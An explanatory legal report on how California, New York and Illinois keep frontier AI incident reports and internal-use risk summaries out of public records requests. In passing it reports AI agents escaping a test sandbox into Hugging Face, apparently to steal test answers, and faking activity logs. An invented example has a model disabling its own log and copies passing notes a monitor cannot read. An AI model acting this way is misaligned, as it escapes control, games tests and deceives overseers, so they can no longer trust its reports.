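# Confidentiality of AI safety information held by US state governments

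## What AI safety information do states hold, and why is its secrecy disputed?

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on the dangers of those models. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two follow in January 2027. Under each law, companies send a state agency two main kinds of document: reports of serious incidents, and periodic summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. A state agency must release its files to anyone who asks unless an exemption applies. All three legislatures have exempted these documents, which may describe valuable methods or weaknesses that a hacker could use. The exemptions keep the documents from voters, researchers and reporters as well as from competitors and attackers.

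### The three laws

California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025. The law is largely meant to gather evidence. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that legislating early on AI risks locking in bad policies, but waiting may leave society exposed. Because most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, SB 53 lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose enough for officials to check their claims.

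New York and Illinois followed the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's law is the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

All three apply to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must file summaries of risks from internal use. The main penalty clauses also name only large developers. They set maximum penalties of $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation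 in the other two states.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Receiving agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
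| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Internal-use risk summary | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| First annual report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

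Only California's reporting channel had to be open by December 2026. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a secure portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. In New York, a new office within the state's banking and insurance regulator will handle reports. The office had no name when the law firm Davis Polk described the act. The New York and Illinois statutes both require the agencies to set up a channel, but no developer has to use one before January 1, 2027.

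### What companies publish, file and keep

The information falls into three groups, according to who gets to see it.

Companies must publish some of this information. A large developer has to post a "frontier AI framework" on its website, describing how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. For smaller developers, this can be a basic sheet listing the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security,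 or to comply with other law. It must then describe the type of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

How much these documents reveal depends heavily on the company. Before SB 53 became law, a California Assembly committee wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. New York requires slightly more, since a framework there must describe the company's practices "in detail".

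A second group of information, chiefly incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, goes only to the state by default. California and Illinois also protect safety staff who report dangers or violations to the authorities. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and a contact for officials.

The summaries may be the most revealing of these filings. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that developers are likely to be the first users of their own models, that their internal models will usually be more capable than the ones they sell, and that they may run them with fewer safeguards. A summary of those risks could give a state agency information that no outsider has, but it could also contain very little, because none of the three laws lists what a summary must include.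 Arnold and Llerena also warn that a company has a reason to assess less when its duty to report depends on a risk assessment and nothing sets a minimum for that assessment.

The company keeps the full text of redacted documents, the raw test results, and the complete assessments from which staff write the summaries. Even Illinois's auditors, who may read unredacted material starting in 2028, can be required to read it on the company's premises without taking notes, and the state then receives a redacted copy of their report. Theft of the state's files would therefore not ordinarily expose model weights or test logs. An investigation might give the state more information. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced one in 2026 after the OpenAI incident described below.

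### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. It is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
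4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not count if this happens in a test designed to elicit the behavior.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

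If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Otherwise the deadlines in the table apply. The report can be very short. The official form must cover the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company's internal use of a model was involved. A developer may send an amended report when it learns more, but the laws do not require it to.

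A developer may also meet the incident rules by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. New York would still get copies of the federal reports. California's law doesn't require these copies, so a designation there could leave Cal OES with no reports from that developer.

An event in the summer of 2026 showed how high the bar is. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off, when the AI agents broke out of their sealed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. No one was hurt and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes this sort of safety evaluation, which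 is probably too broad a reading. Arnold and Llerena note that the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question, and OpenAI had not set out to elicit an attack on a real company. They still doubted that the fourth kind applied, mostly because it is hard to show that the break-in demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and partly because it was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything.

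State officials took the same view of the outcome. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Later that month, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation which found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception much stronger than it was in July, but it does not settle the question of catastrophic risk.

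Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California does not have to produce its first anonymized report on incidents until 2027. Even if the state has received no incident reports from companies, that would not prove they are breaking the law, because few events have to be reported.

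States may well receive fuller safety reports, which would make it more important who can read them. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI itself asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the state's recommendations for new legislation, which included wider incident reporting and independent testing at every stage of a model's development.

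### Public records acts and trade secrets

A public records act gives anyone the right to see government records. People usually don't have to give a reason for a request, and the agency must supply the record unless the law provides an exemption. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency can often remove that part and release the rest. In California, the right of access also has a basis in the state constitution. A 2026 court petition against the city of San Diego, posted by the First Amendment Coalition (2026), describes the state's act as creating "a presumption of disclosure". Cal OES, which keeps AI incident reports confidential, is subject to the act like any other state agency. Its *Public Records Act Request* page says staff may need to review and redact a record before releasing it. The page also directs visitors to a database of reported spills.

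New York's public records law is called the Freedom of Information Law, and Illinois's is called the Freedom of Information Act. The Illinois act is easily confused with the federal act of the same name, which covers only federal agencies. Cal OES is a state agency, so a request to it under the federal act would have no force. Each state decides which of its own records are open. The federal act becomes relevant only if a federal agency obtains a copy of a state's report.

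One common ground for withholding a record is that it contains a trade secret, which is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A cheaper way of training a model could qualify if the company restricts who may read about it. Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no fixed term. It lasts as long as the information stays secret, so publication can end it. A company's wish to hide an embarrassing accident does not by itself make the accident a trade secret.

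### Who wants what: an invented example

Suppose that a developer called Merrowby files an internal-use risk summary with all three states in April 2027. The company and everything about it are invented. Its summary runs to two pages, and four passages matter:

1. Merrowby's engineers use an unreleased model, M4, which writes most of the company's code and works unattended for up to three days at a time.
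2. A new training method, which the summary outlines in a paragraph, made M4 a third cheaper to train than the model before it.
3. The software that monitors M4 does not read the notes that copies of M4 leave for one another in shared files. Engineers expect to close this gap in June.
4. Twice in March, during ordinary work, M4 switched off part of its own activity log. Merrowby judged the catastrophic risk to be low and filed no incident report.

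The second passage is the one worth money to Merrowby, since a competitor could save a great deal by copying the method. An attacker would care far more about the third, because someone already inside Merrowby's network could use the shared files to pass instructions to M4 without setting off an alarm. The third passage loses most of its value to an attacker once the engineers have closed the gap in the monitoring, while the training method may be worth protecting for years.

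The public's claim is strongest for the fourth passage, and it has some claim to the first. Merrowby decided for itself that the logging episodes were not a critical safety incident. An outside researcher who read the passage might disagree, and a voter might want to know whether anyone at the agency had questioned the decision. The legislature's findings in SB 53 also support disclosure, since it declared that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". The Hugging Face case offers some practical evidence. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts, many of them writing in posts and blogs, with much of the useful early analysis, which was possible only because OpenAI had chosen to publish an account.

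State officials are in a more awkward position because they need all four passages to do their work, and they need Merrowby to be equally frank in July. The laws do not prescribe what goes into a summary, so the company could have written a much vaguer one, as long as it did not mislead. A company that expects its summary to appear in a newspaper will probably write a vaguer one. The legislature also justified the secrecy in SB 53 on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". But Arnold and Llerena, who want companies to have firm assurances of confidentiality, argue in the same article that information is "considerably less useful if locked away in a state agency".

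These interests conflict partly because all four passages are in one document. A records officer could redact the second and third and release the others, roughly as agencies do with many business records. But the special exemptions in the three laws cover the whole summary, including the passages that would be of little use to a competitor or an attacker.

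## Would ordinary public records law protect AI safety reports?

Ordinary public records law would protect some passages of an AI safety report but not others. Without the special exemptions, a records officer handling a request for Merrowby's April summary would have to review it passage by passage, withhold whatever fitted an exemption in the general act, and release the rest. The officer would probably withhold the new training method and release the admission that M4 switched off part of its activity log. The description of the gap in the monitoring software fits a New York exemption fairly well, but in California the only basis for withholding it is a case-by-case balancing test.

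In a state without a frontier AI law, a company can rely only on the ordinary public records exemptions. Such a state can still obtain AI safety information, for instance when its attorney general investigates a developer or when a company chooses to brief the state's emergency managers.

### The presumption of openness

In all three states, an agency must justify withholding a record. Under California's *Government Code section 7922.000*, it must show either that an express exemption covers the record or that the public interest in secrecy "clearly outweighs" the public interest in disclosure. Illinois requires clear and convincing evidence that an exemption applies, a stricter standard than the usual one in civil cases. New York requires a specific justification for each refusal, and an agency there may not withhold a record merely because of its type, for example because it is an AI safety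 report.

California's act also requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. This separation is easy in a two-page summary with four distinct passages.

California adds a constitutional rule, which voters approved in 2004. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1821 (Pacheco)* (2026), an analysis of a records bill, the rule requires courts to read a law broadly if it furthers public access and narrowly if it limits access. It also requires the legislature to accompany any new limit with findings that identify the interest it protects and explain why that interest needs protection. The California Legislature's *AB 2091* (2010), which created an exemption for the security of government computers, included such findings. The statement in SB 53 that disclosure could threaten public safety serves the same purpose.

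The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives legal help to journalists, argues that the constitutional right also tips the balancing test toward disclosure, because most reasons for secrecy have no constitutional basis. That is an advocate's reading, and a developer would reply that its trade secrets are property, which the US Constitution does protect. But the rule that exemptions must be read narrowly makes it risky for a company to rely on one that only roughly fits.

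### What the exemptions cover

The California Public Records Act contains a set of exemption categories and a general "catch-all", and other statutes add several hundred more exemptions, according to the First Amendment Coalition's *CPRA Primer* (2024). Only a few of these could plausibly cover an AI safety report. The table compares those few with their counterparts in New York's Freedom of Information Law and Illinois's Freedom of Information Act.

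| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Trade secrets, unless secrecy would tend to conceal fraud or work injustice | Trade secrets, and other business information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury | Trade secrets and business information that a company supplied under a claim of confidentiality, if release would cause competitive harm |
| Security | Weaknesses in a public agency's own computer systems | Security of computer systems belonging to an agency or to an entity that shared information with it | Vulnerability assessments and security measures concerning attacks on a community's people, systems or facilities, if release could expose the weakness |
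| Law enforcement | Complaints to, and investigations by, the Attorney General, Cal OES and the police; some investigatory files of other agencies | Records compiled for law enforcement, if release would cause a listed harm | Enforcement and police records, if release would cause a listed harm |
| Anything else | Secrecy must clearly outweigh disclosure | No general balancing exemption | No general balancing exemption |

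California's public records act has no general exemption for trade secrets, but it exempts records that other laws protect, and the state's rules of evidence give the owner of a trade secret a privilege to refuse to disclose it. The privilege does not apply if it would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". A requester could argue that hiding a known danger works an injustice, though the phrase gives judges little guidance.

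New York's exemption is wider because it also covers business information that is not strictly a trade secret. In *Encore College Bookstores v. Auxiliary Service Corporation* (1995), a bookseller wanted the list of course textbooks that a rival had compiled for a state college. The state's highest court held that the rival did not have to prove actual harm, only that the two companies competed and that release was likely to cause substantial injury. Illinois requires a company to claim confidentiality when it supplies the information, so a developer that does not mark its summary as confidential could weaken its case against a later request.

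The security exemptions differ more. California's *Government Code section 7929.210* covers records that would reveal weaknesses in "an information technology system of a public agency". Merrowby is a private company, so the exemption doesn't cover a gap in its monitoring. The California Legislature has addressed a similar omission before, with a separate exemption for risk assessments that railroads file with Cal OES and the state's utilities regulator. New York's exemption extends to the systems of an outside entity that has shared information with an agency. Illinois's exemption lists cybersecurity vulnerabilities as an example, but it is uncertain whether one developer's internal network is part of a "community's" systems.

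Law enforcement exemptions depend on why the agency has the record. California's version is in California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 473* (2021), which renumbered the state's public records act, so older court cases cite different section numbers. The exemption protects complaints to the Attorney General and Cal OES, as well as records of their investigations. A covered employee's report to the Attorney General looks much like a complaint, but a developer's routine quarterly summary does not, and it is hard to call the summary part of an investigation. In a 2017 case about license plate cameras, the California Supreme Court held that scanning every passing car was not an investigation, because the police were not looking into any particular crime. A filing that every large developer must make, suspected of anything or not, seems closer to those scans than to an investigation.

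If the Attorney General did investigate Merrowby, the interview notes and correspondence would probably be exempt. The April summary would not automatically become exempt, because the same court said in *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993) that an agency cannot shield a record merely by placing it in a file labeled "investigatory". In New York and Illinois, the exemption would also depend on whether release would do harm, for example by interfering with the investigation.

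California's balancing test is the last resort, and its results are hard to predict. It weighs the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in disclosure, so any profits Merrowby might lose do not count in themselves. In *Los Angeles Unified School District v. Superior Court*, the California Court of Appeal let the school district withhold the names of teachers attached to scores that rated their performance. In *Becerra v. Superior Court*, the Court of Appeal did not let the state's Department of Justice withhold police misconduct files. It accepted that the test might apply, but found that the department had not shown that the interest in secrecy clearly outweighed the interest in disclosure. An agency therefore needs evidence about the particular record. For an AI safety report, that would probably mean a statement from an engineer explaining what an attacker could do with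 the passage the agency wants to withhold.

### Merrowby's summary, passage by passage

Suppose that a reporter asks all three states for the April summary in the week it arrives, and that no special exemption exists.

The passage on the training method is the easiest to protect. All three trade secret exemptions apply if Merrowby can show that it restricts access to the method even among its own staff. A cautious officer would redact the paragraph outlining the method but might release the fact that costs had fallen.

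The passage on the monitoring gap is a harder case. A competitor would gain little from it, so it may not be a trade secret. New York's security exemption covers it, since Merrowby has shared information with the agency and release would endanger Merrowby's own systems. An officer in Illinois would have a reasonable argument for withholding it. An officer in California would have to rely on the balancing test, where the case for secrecy is strong only while the gap is open, so a second request in July might succeed even if the first had failed.

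No exemption obviously protects the passage about the activity log, which is embarrassing but not a trade secret. An attacker could make little use of the episodes unless the passage explains how M4 disabled the log. The best argument for withholding it in California is that companies will stop being frank if their admissions become public. But the same argument would apply to any unflattering document that a regulated business files, and a court, which must read exemptions narrowly, may want more than a prediction about how companies will behave.

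The remaining passage, about M4 working unattended for up to three days, would probably be redacted too, because Merrowby could argue that it shows rivals how far the company trusts its own models. That argument would be weaker if Merrowby had already publicized something similar.

Suppose that Merrowby's July filing contains a fuller summary, which describes a new test of whether M4 can help someone make a dangerous virus and gives M4's score. The trade secret exemptions could well cover the test's details, because the test may have been expensive to build and may stop working if the questions leak and later models train on them. California would also have a good reason for secrecy under the balancing test if the questions themselves taught readers something dangerous.

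Whether the score would be protected is less clear. It does not reveal how to make a virus, and voters might want to know it. But M4 is unreleased, and a competitor could use the score to estimate how far ahead Merrowby is. That argument would be strongest under New York's test of competitive injury. It would be much weaker once Merrowby released M4 and published similar results.

### Agencies may withhold, but often need not

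Even where an exemption fits, the company cannot be sure that the agency will use it. Most ordinary exemptions permit an agency to withhold a record but don't require it to. The California Court of Appeal called the exemptions in the state's main list "permissive, not mandatory" in *Amgen Inc. v. The California Correctional Health Care Services* (2020). New York's highest court has read that state's law the same way, and Illinois courts have held that the exemptions authorize withholding but do not forbid release. Unless another law forbids release, as one does for police personnel files in California, an official who thinks the public should know about M4's activity log may release the passage.

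Under California's act, an agency that chooses to disclose an exempt record to one member of the public generally cannot use the exemption to withhold it from others. Cal OES could not, for example, give the training method to a professor and then refuse it to Merrowby's closest rival. Illinois courts have also said that voluntary disclosure to one person can prevent an agency from claiming the exemption against another. But the California Supreme Court decided in *Ardon v. City of Los Angeles* (2016) that a city had not waived its exemptions by releasing documents by mistake. Different rules apply when an agency shares a record with another government agency.

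An official's promise of confidentiality does not by itself protect a report from disclosure. In *San Gabriel Tribune v. Superior Court* (1983), a California city had assured a waste company that it would keep confidential the financial data the company supplied to justify higher rates. A newspaper requested the data, and the Court of Appeal held that the assurance could not turn a public record into a private one. In a state without a frontier AI law, an emergency manager who promises a developer confidentiality in good faith may still have to hand over the file. A written promise is still useful because it helps the developer show that it took reasonable steps to keep its secret.

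### How a dispute runs

A requester can challenge an agency's refusal in court. In California, the judge may read the disputed passages in private before ruling, and a requester who wins can recover legal costs from the agency. New York requires an appeal within the agency first. In Illinois, a requester can ask the Attorney General's Public Access Counselor to review the refusal instead of suing.

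When an agency intends to release a record, the company that submitted it must act quickly to prevent the release. New York has the most developed procedure. A company can ask for trade secret protection when it files a record with a state agency. If someone later requests the record, the agency must notify the company and give it time to explain why the information should stay secret. The company can then appeal and go to court, where it carries the burden of proof. California's public records act has no general requirement that agencies notify the company or give it time to respond, although agencies often notify it anyway.

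A submitter that sues to prevent release brings a reverse records suit. California's act does not provide for one, so the company has to bring an independent action. A court will not order an agency to use its discretion in a particular way, so the company has to show that the agency has no discretion because some law prohibits the release. People have based such suits on the constitutional right to privacy and on the statute that keeps police personnel files confidential. It is much less clear that a trade secret is enough.

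The requester is often not a party to these suits, and joining one can be expensive. In a 2018 case involving a Sacramento newspaper, the Court of Appeal held that the records act does not entitle a requester to legal fees for helping to defeat a reverse suit. Another California statute can allow fees, but only in cases that meet its public benefit test. A graduate student who wants to read about M4 probably will not take that financial risk, though a newspaper may.

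### Three companies that sued

A 2017 California law requires drug manufacturers to give certain purchasers 60 days' notice of large price increases, so that the purchasers can look for cheaper alternatives. In November 2018 Amgen sent a notice marked "Confidential", covering 13 drugs, to more than 170 registered recipients. One recipient was California Correctional Health Care Services, a state agency that provides medical care in prisons. Reuters asked the agency for the notices it had received. The agency told Amgen that it knew of no legal reason to refuse and would release the notice on December 17 unless a court stopped it.

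Amgen sued and won a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until the case is decided. An Amgen employee had testified that competitors could use the notice to undercut the company's prices. The trial judge thought the information was still secret because there was no evidence that the purchasers had passed it on.

The California Court of Appeal reversed the order in April 2020. Amgen had to prove that the recipients had kept the notice secret and would keep doing so, and it had offered no evidence of either. No contract or statute bound the recipients to secrecy. They also bargained with Amgen, so they could profit from the information even if they told nobody else. It did not matter that the law had forced Amgen to send the notice. The judges noted that the same 2017 law expressly required confidentiality for some other filings, but not for price notices.

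The judges also doubted whether Amgen could have sued at all. The trade secret privilege normally applies in proceedings where someone can be forced to testify, and the legislature had borrowed it as an exemption that agencies could choose to use. The judges said it was "not a foregone conclusion" that a company could use the privilege to stop an agency from disclosing a record, but they did not have to decide because Amgen had already lost on the facts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the state's highest court to take the case. Its *U.S. Chamber Amicus Letter* (2020) argued that California had long protected trade secrets and that the 2017 law had not changed this. The court declined to hear the case in August 2020, according to the Chamber's *Amgen Inc. v. California Correctional Health Care Services* (2020), so the question remained unresolved.

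An AI developer is better placed than Amgen in one respect. It files its summary with a few government offices that do not compete or bargain with it, while Amgen disclosed its information to 170 purchasers. The Court of Appeal distinguished Amgen's case from *Masonite* (1996), in which regulators accidentally gave a company's air pollution data to two environmental groups. That data remained a trade secret, largely because the law required the regulators to keep it confidential. A developer that files with an agency under no such duty would be somewhere between the two cases, and would be wise to get a written confidentiality agreement.

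Amgen's defeat also came too late to help Reuters. Amgen had already put its price changes into effect and dropped its suit, because the notice no longer contained any secrets. The court noted that a drug company has little reason to continue such a case after the 60 days are over. A temporary order could likewise be enough for Merrowby. If it kept the monitoring gap secret from April until the engineers finished their work in June, the company would have all the secrecy it needed, even if an appeal court ruled against it the following year.

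**Waymo and its driverless cars.** This case involved information closer to what AI safety reports contain. In early 2021, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, applied for a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Its application described how the cars operate and interact with support staff. According to Kennedy, a writer for the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology*, the contested topics included how Waymo would handle emergencies and what it would do if a car drove somewhere it was not supposed to. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported that Waymo also wanted to keep descriptions of crashes secret.

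A person who was not publicly identified requested the application in 2021. The DMV let Waymo prepare a redacted version, and the requester challenged some of the redactions. Waymo withdrew a few of them in January 2022. The DMV then said it would release everything unredacted unless a court ordered otherwise, and Waymo sued within days.

In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), a Sacramento County Superior Court judge found Waymo's likelihood of success "very high" and granted a preliminary injunction. Waymo had submitted detailed statements about why it needed the redactions, and nobody had offered evidence that secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice. The DMV did not oppose the order, and the requester never appeared, which Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) identified as a key factor in the outcome.

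The ruling is therefore weak evidence about how a contested case would end. It came from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other courts, and at a preliminary stage. The judge did not go through the redactions one by one, or discuss the Court of Appeal's doubt about whether a trade secret can support a reverse suit. The case is a better illustration of how an agency may behave. The DMV neither defended the public's access nor took responsibility for withholding anything, and left the decision to a court in which only Waymo argued. An AI developer with good lawyers could win in the same way, even over a passage that no exemption covers.

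The third case, over Lyft and Uber rides in Seattle, came out differently, partly because the requester and the city both fought the case. Seattle required Lyft and Rasier, an Uber subsidiary, to report their ride counts by zip code every quarter. The city had promised the highest level of confidentiality it could offer "within the confines of state law". In January 2016 a Texas resident, Jeff Kirk, asked for the reports for the second half of 2015. Researchers use such data to look for redlining, which here means worse service in neighborhoods where many residents are not white.

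The trial judge ruled that the zip code data were trade secrets and permanently barred their release. In *Lyft, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2018), a majority of the Washington Supreme Court agreed that the data were trade secrets, though it called this "a close question". It reversed the order because trade secrets must also meet the test for blocking release in Washington's public records act. The companies had to prove both that release was clearly against the public interest and that it would do substantial, irreparable harm to a person or to a vital government function. The vote was 5 to 4, according to the law firm Foster Garvey's *Washington Supreme Court Holds Trade Secrets Not Categorically Excluded From Disclosure*. The court sent the case back to the trial court to apply the stricter test, and an Uber spokesman told Government Technology that the company would continue to oppose release.

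The decision rests on a Washington state statute, so it does not bind courts in California, New York or Illinois, but it would matter to a developer that shared a safety report with Washington state officials. Even if Merrowby proved there that its virus test score was a trade secret, it might still have to explain why the public should not see it. Its training method would be much safer from disclosure, because few members of the public have any use for it and a rival could do lasting damage with it.

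### California's 2026 bill on records requests

Some California officials wanted to make requests harder. Assemblymember Blanca Pacheco's AB 1821 would originally have charged many requesters for the time staff spent searching. Pacheco reduced it to a change in deadlines, and it passed the Assembly in May 2026, but an amendment on June 10 brought back the stricter measures. CalMatters' *This lawmaker's proposal could make California 'the most secretive state'* (2026) reported that agencies could have charged at least $88 an hour to search for and review records they judged to be for commercial use. They could also have asked a court to find that a requester was acting with malicious intent, and stopped work on the request while the court decided. The news media and universities would have been exempt from the commercial fee, but a rival developer asking for Merrowby's summary would probably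 have had to pay it.

Dozens of groups objected, and the First Amendment Coalition called the amended bill "a major attack on transparency" in *FAC opposes AB 1821* (2026). On June 25 Pacheco removed the fees and the court procedure. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that many opponents then became neutral, but Wolffe (2026), in *Fierce opposition tanks plan to restrict access to California government records*, reported that dozens of groups still opposed the bill. The Northern California chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists described what was left as a one-word change.

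AB 1821 became law on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1821* (2026). An agency now has 10 business days, instead of 10 calendar days, to say whether it has a record and will release it, and it can take up to 14 more business days in unusual circumstances. For a request made in April 2027, the two periods could total almost five weeks, and the agency may take longer still to hand over the record. The law does not change the exemptions.

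## What do the California, New York and Illinois AI laws keep secret?

All three laws exempt incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from public records requests. California and Illinois also exempt covered employee reports, and Illinois exempts the confidential records of its audits. Each exemption applies to the whole document, so a records officer can refuse a request for Merrowby's April summary without reviewing it passage by passage. But the exemptions cover only particular filings. Only the ordinary exemptions protect an official's memo about the summary or a letter from Merrowby answering questions about it. An agency may withhold an incident report, but none of the three laws clearly forbids releasing it.

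### The exemptions compared

The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts three kinds of records from public disclosure: incident reports submitted to Cal OES, reports of internal-use risk assessments, and covered employee reports. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* follows California's wording closely but leaves out employee reports, since the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. The Illinois General Assembly exempted the same three kinds of records as California, plus the unredacted version of an audit report, and the auditor's notes and working papers, if the state ever obtains them.

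In the table, "not covered" means that a record has no special exemption. An ordinary one may still apply.

| Record | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's incident report | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Internal-use risk summary | Exempt | Exempt, though the clause cites a doubtful section number | Exempt |
| Covered employee report | Exempt | Not covered | Exempt, though the clause cites the wrong section |
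| Incident report from a member of the public | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Unredacted audit report and auditor's working papers | No audit required | No audit required | Exempt |
| Urgent warning to the police | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ownership disclosure statement | No statement required | Not covered | Not covered |
| Agency staff's own analysis | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
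| Letters and emails about a filing | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

All three states must accept incident reports from anyone, and the exemptions do not depend on who wrote the report. If a university researcher told Cal OES that M4 had deceived Merrowby, the agency could refuse to give a newspaper the report, even if the researcher had used only public information. The researcher could still give the newspaper a copy.

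It is less clear whether the exemption covers a report of an event that turns out not to be a critical safety incident. Suppose that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack as a precaution, before Cal OES decided that it fell below the threshold. A requester could argue that the exemption did not apply, because there was no critical safety incident to report and California courts must read exemptions narrowly. OpenAI could reply that the official form requires the filer to explain why the event qualifies, so the document is a report of a critical safety incident whatever the agency decides later. OpenAI probably has the better argument, since the requester's reading would give the most cautious companies the least protection. California and Illinois also encourage developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, and both statutes call these "critical safety incidents" as well,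 which suggests that the legislatures did not intend companies to lose protection when a reported event falls short of the definition.

### Two doubtful section numbers

New York's exemption covers reports of internal-use risk assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to file summaries of those assessments is in section 1422. Section 1421 deals with the documents that companies must publish.

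The New York State Legislature passed the amending bill with this reference in it, and the consolidated statute still has it. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, a page on a site that republishes state laws, showed the same number when the site checked it on October 24, 2026. A commentary on the act from IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works, also repeats the number without remark. The wrong reference probably arose because New York's drafters started from California's law, which places the filing duty in its section on published documents and correctly cites that section in the exemption. New York moved the duty to the next section and apparently did not update the exemption.

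A requester could argue that the exemption does not cover the summaries companies file under section 1422, because nobody files a summary under section 1421. This argument matters most for the passage about M4's activity log, which no ordinary exemption clearly protects.

The requester would probably lose. The words "pursuant to section 1421" can refer to the assessments instead of the report. Section 1421 requires a large developer to write and follow a framework that covers "assessing and managing catastrophic risk" from internal use. On this reading, Merrowby assesses the risk under section 1421 and reports on it under section 1422, and the statute contains no mistake. The requester's reading would also give the clause almost no effect, since the documents that section 1421 requires are already public, and courts generally avoid interpretations that make a clause pointless. Section 1422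 also requires the new office to let companies submit their summaries "confidentially", which would make little sense if anyone could then obtain them on request.

A newspaper's lawyer could still base an argument on the number in good faith, and Merrowby might wait months for a court to reject it. The legislature can remove the doubt by changing that one number, ideally before companies begin filing in 2027.

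The Illinois act contains a clearer mistake. It exempts "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Section 30 only requires companies to keep obeying other laws. Employees make no reports under it, so reading the grammar differently doesn't fix the problem. A court would probably read the number as 20, since the act uses "covered employee" only for the safety staff whom Section 20 protects. But an employee deciding whether to report a danger has more to lose than Merrowby does if that prediction is wrong.

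The final official digest of the California bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), contains a similar slip. This summary describes the exempt assessments as covering risk from "internet use", but the law itself correctly refers to "internal use".

### Records that the exemptions leave out

The gaps are easiest to see in the documents created after a filing. Suppose that in May 2027 an analyst at Cal OES reads Merrowby's summary and writes a memo to her supervisor, quoting the passage about the activity log and arguing that Merrowby should have filed an incident report. She then emails the company for details, and Merrowby replies with a six-page letter explaining exactly how M4 disabled the log. None of these three documents is an incident report or a summary, and the letter would be far more useful to an attacker than anything in the original filing.

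Merrowby would say that the exemption must cover the passages quoted in the memo, because otherwise an official could end the protection by copying a paragraph. That is a strong argument for redacting the quotations but a weaker one for withholding the rest of the memo. In California, the legislature's findings are supposed to justify whatever a law makes secret, and the findings in SB 53 mention only incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports. Illinois's act also weakens the case for withholding the rest. Its drafters had thought about derived records, since it exempts "derivative documents" that an auditor prepares, but it has no similar clause for documents that state employees prepare. If a reporter asked for the analyst's memo, Cal OES would probably have to justify withholding her own conclusions under an ordinary exemption, such as the balancing test.

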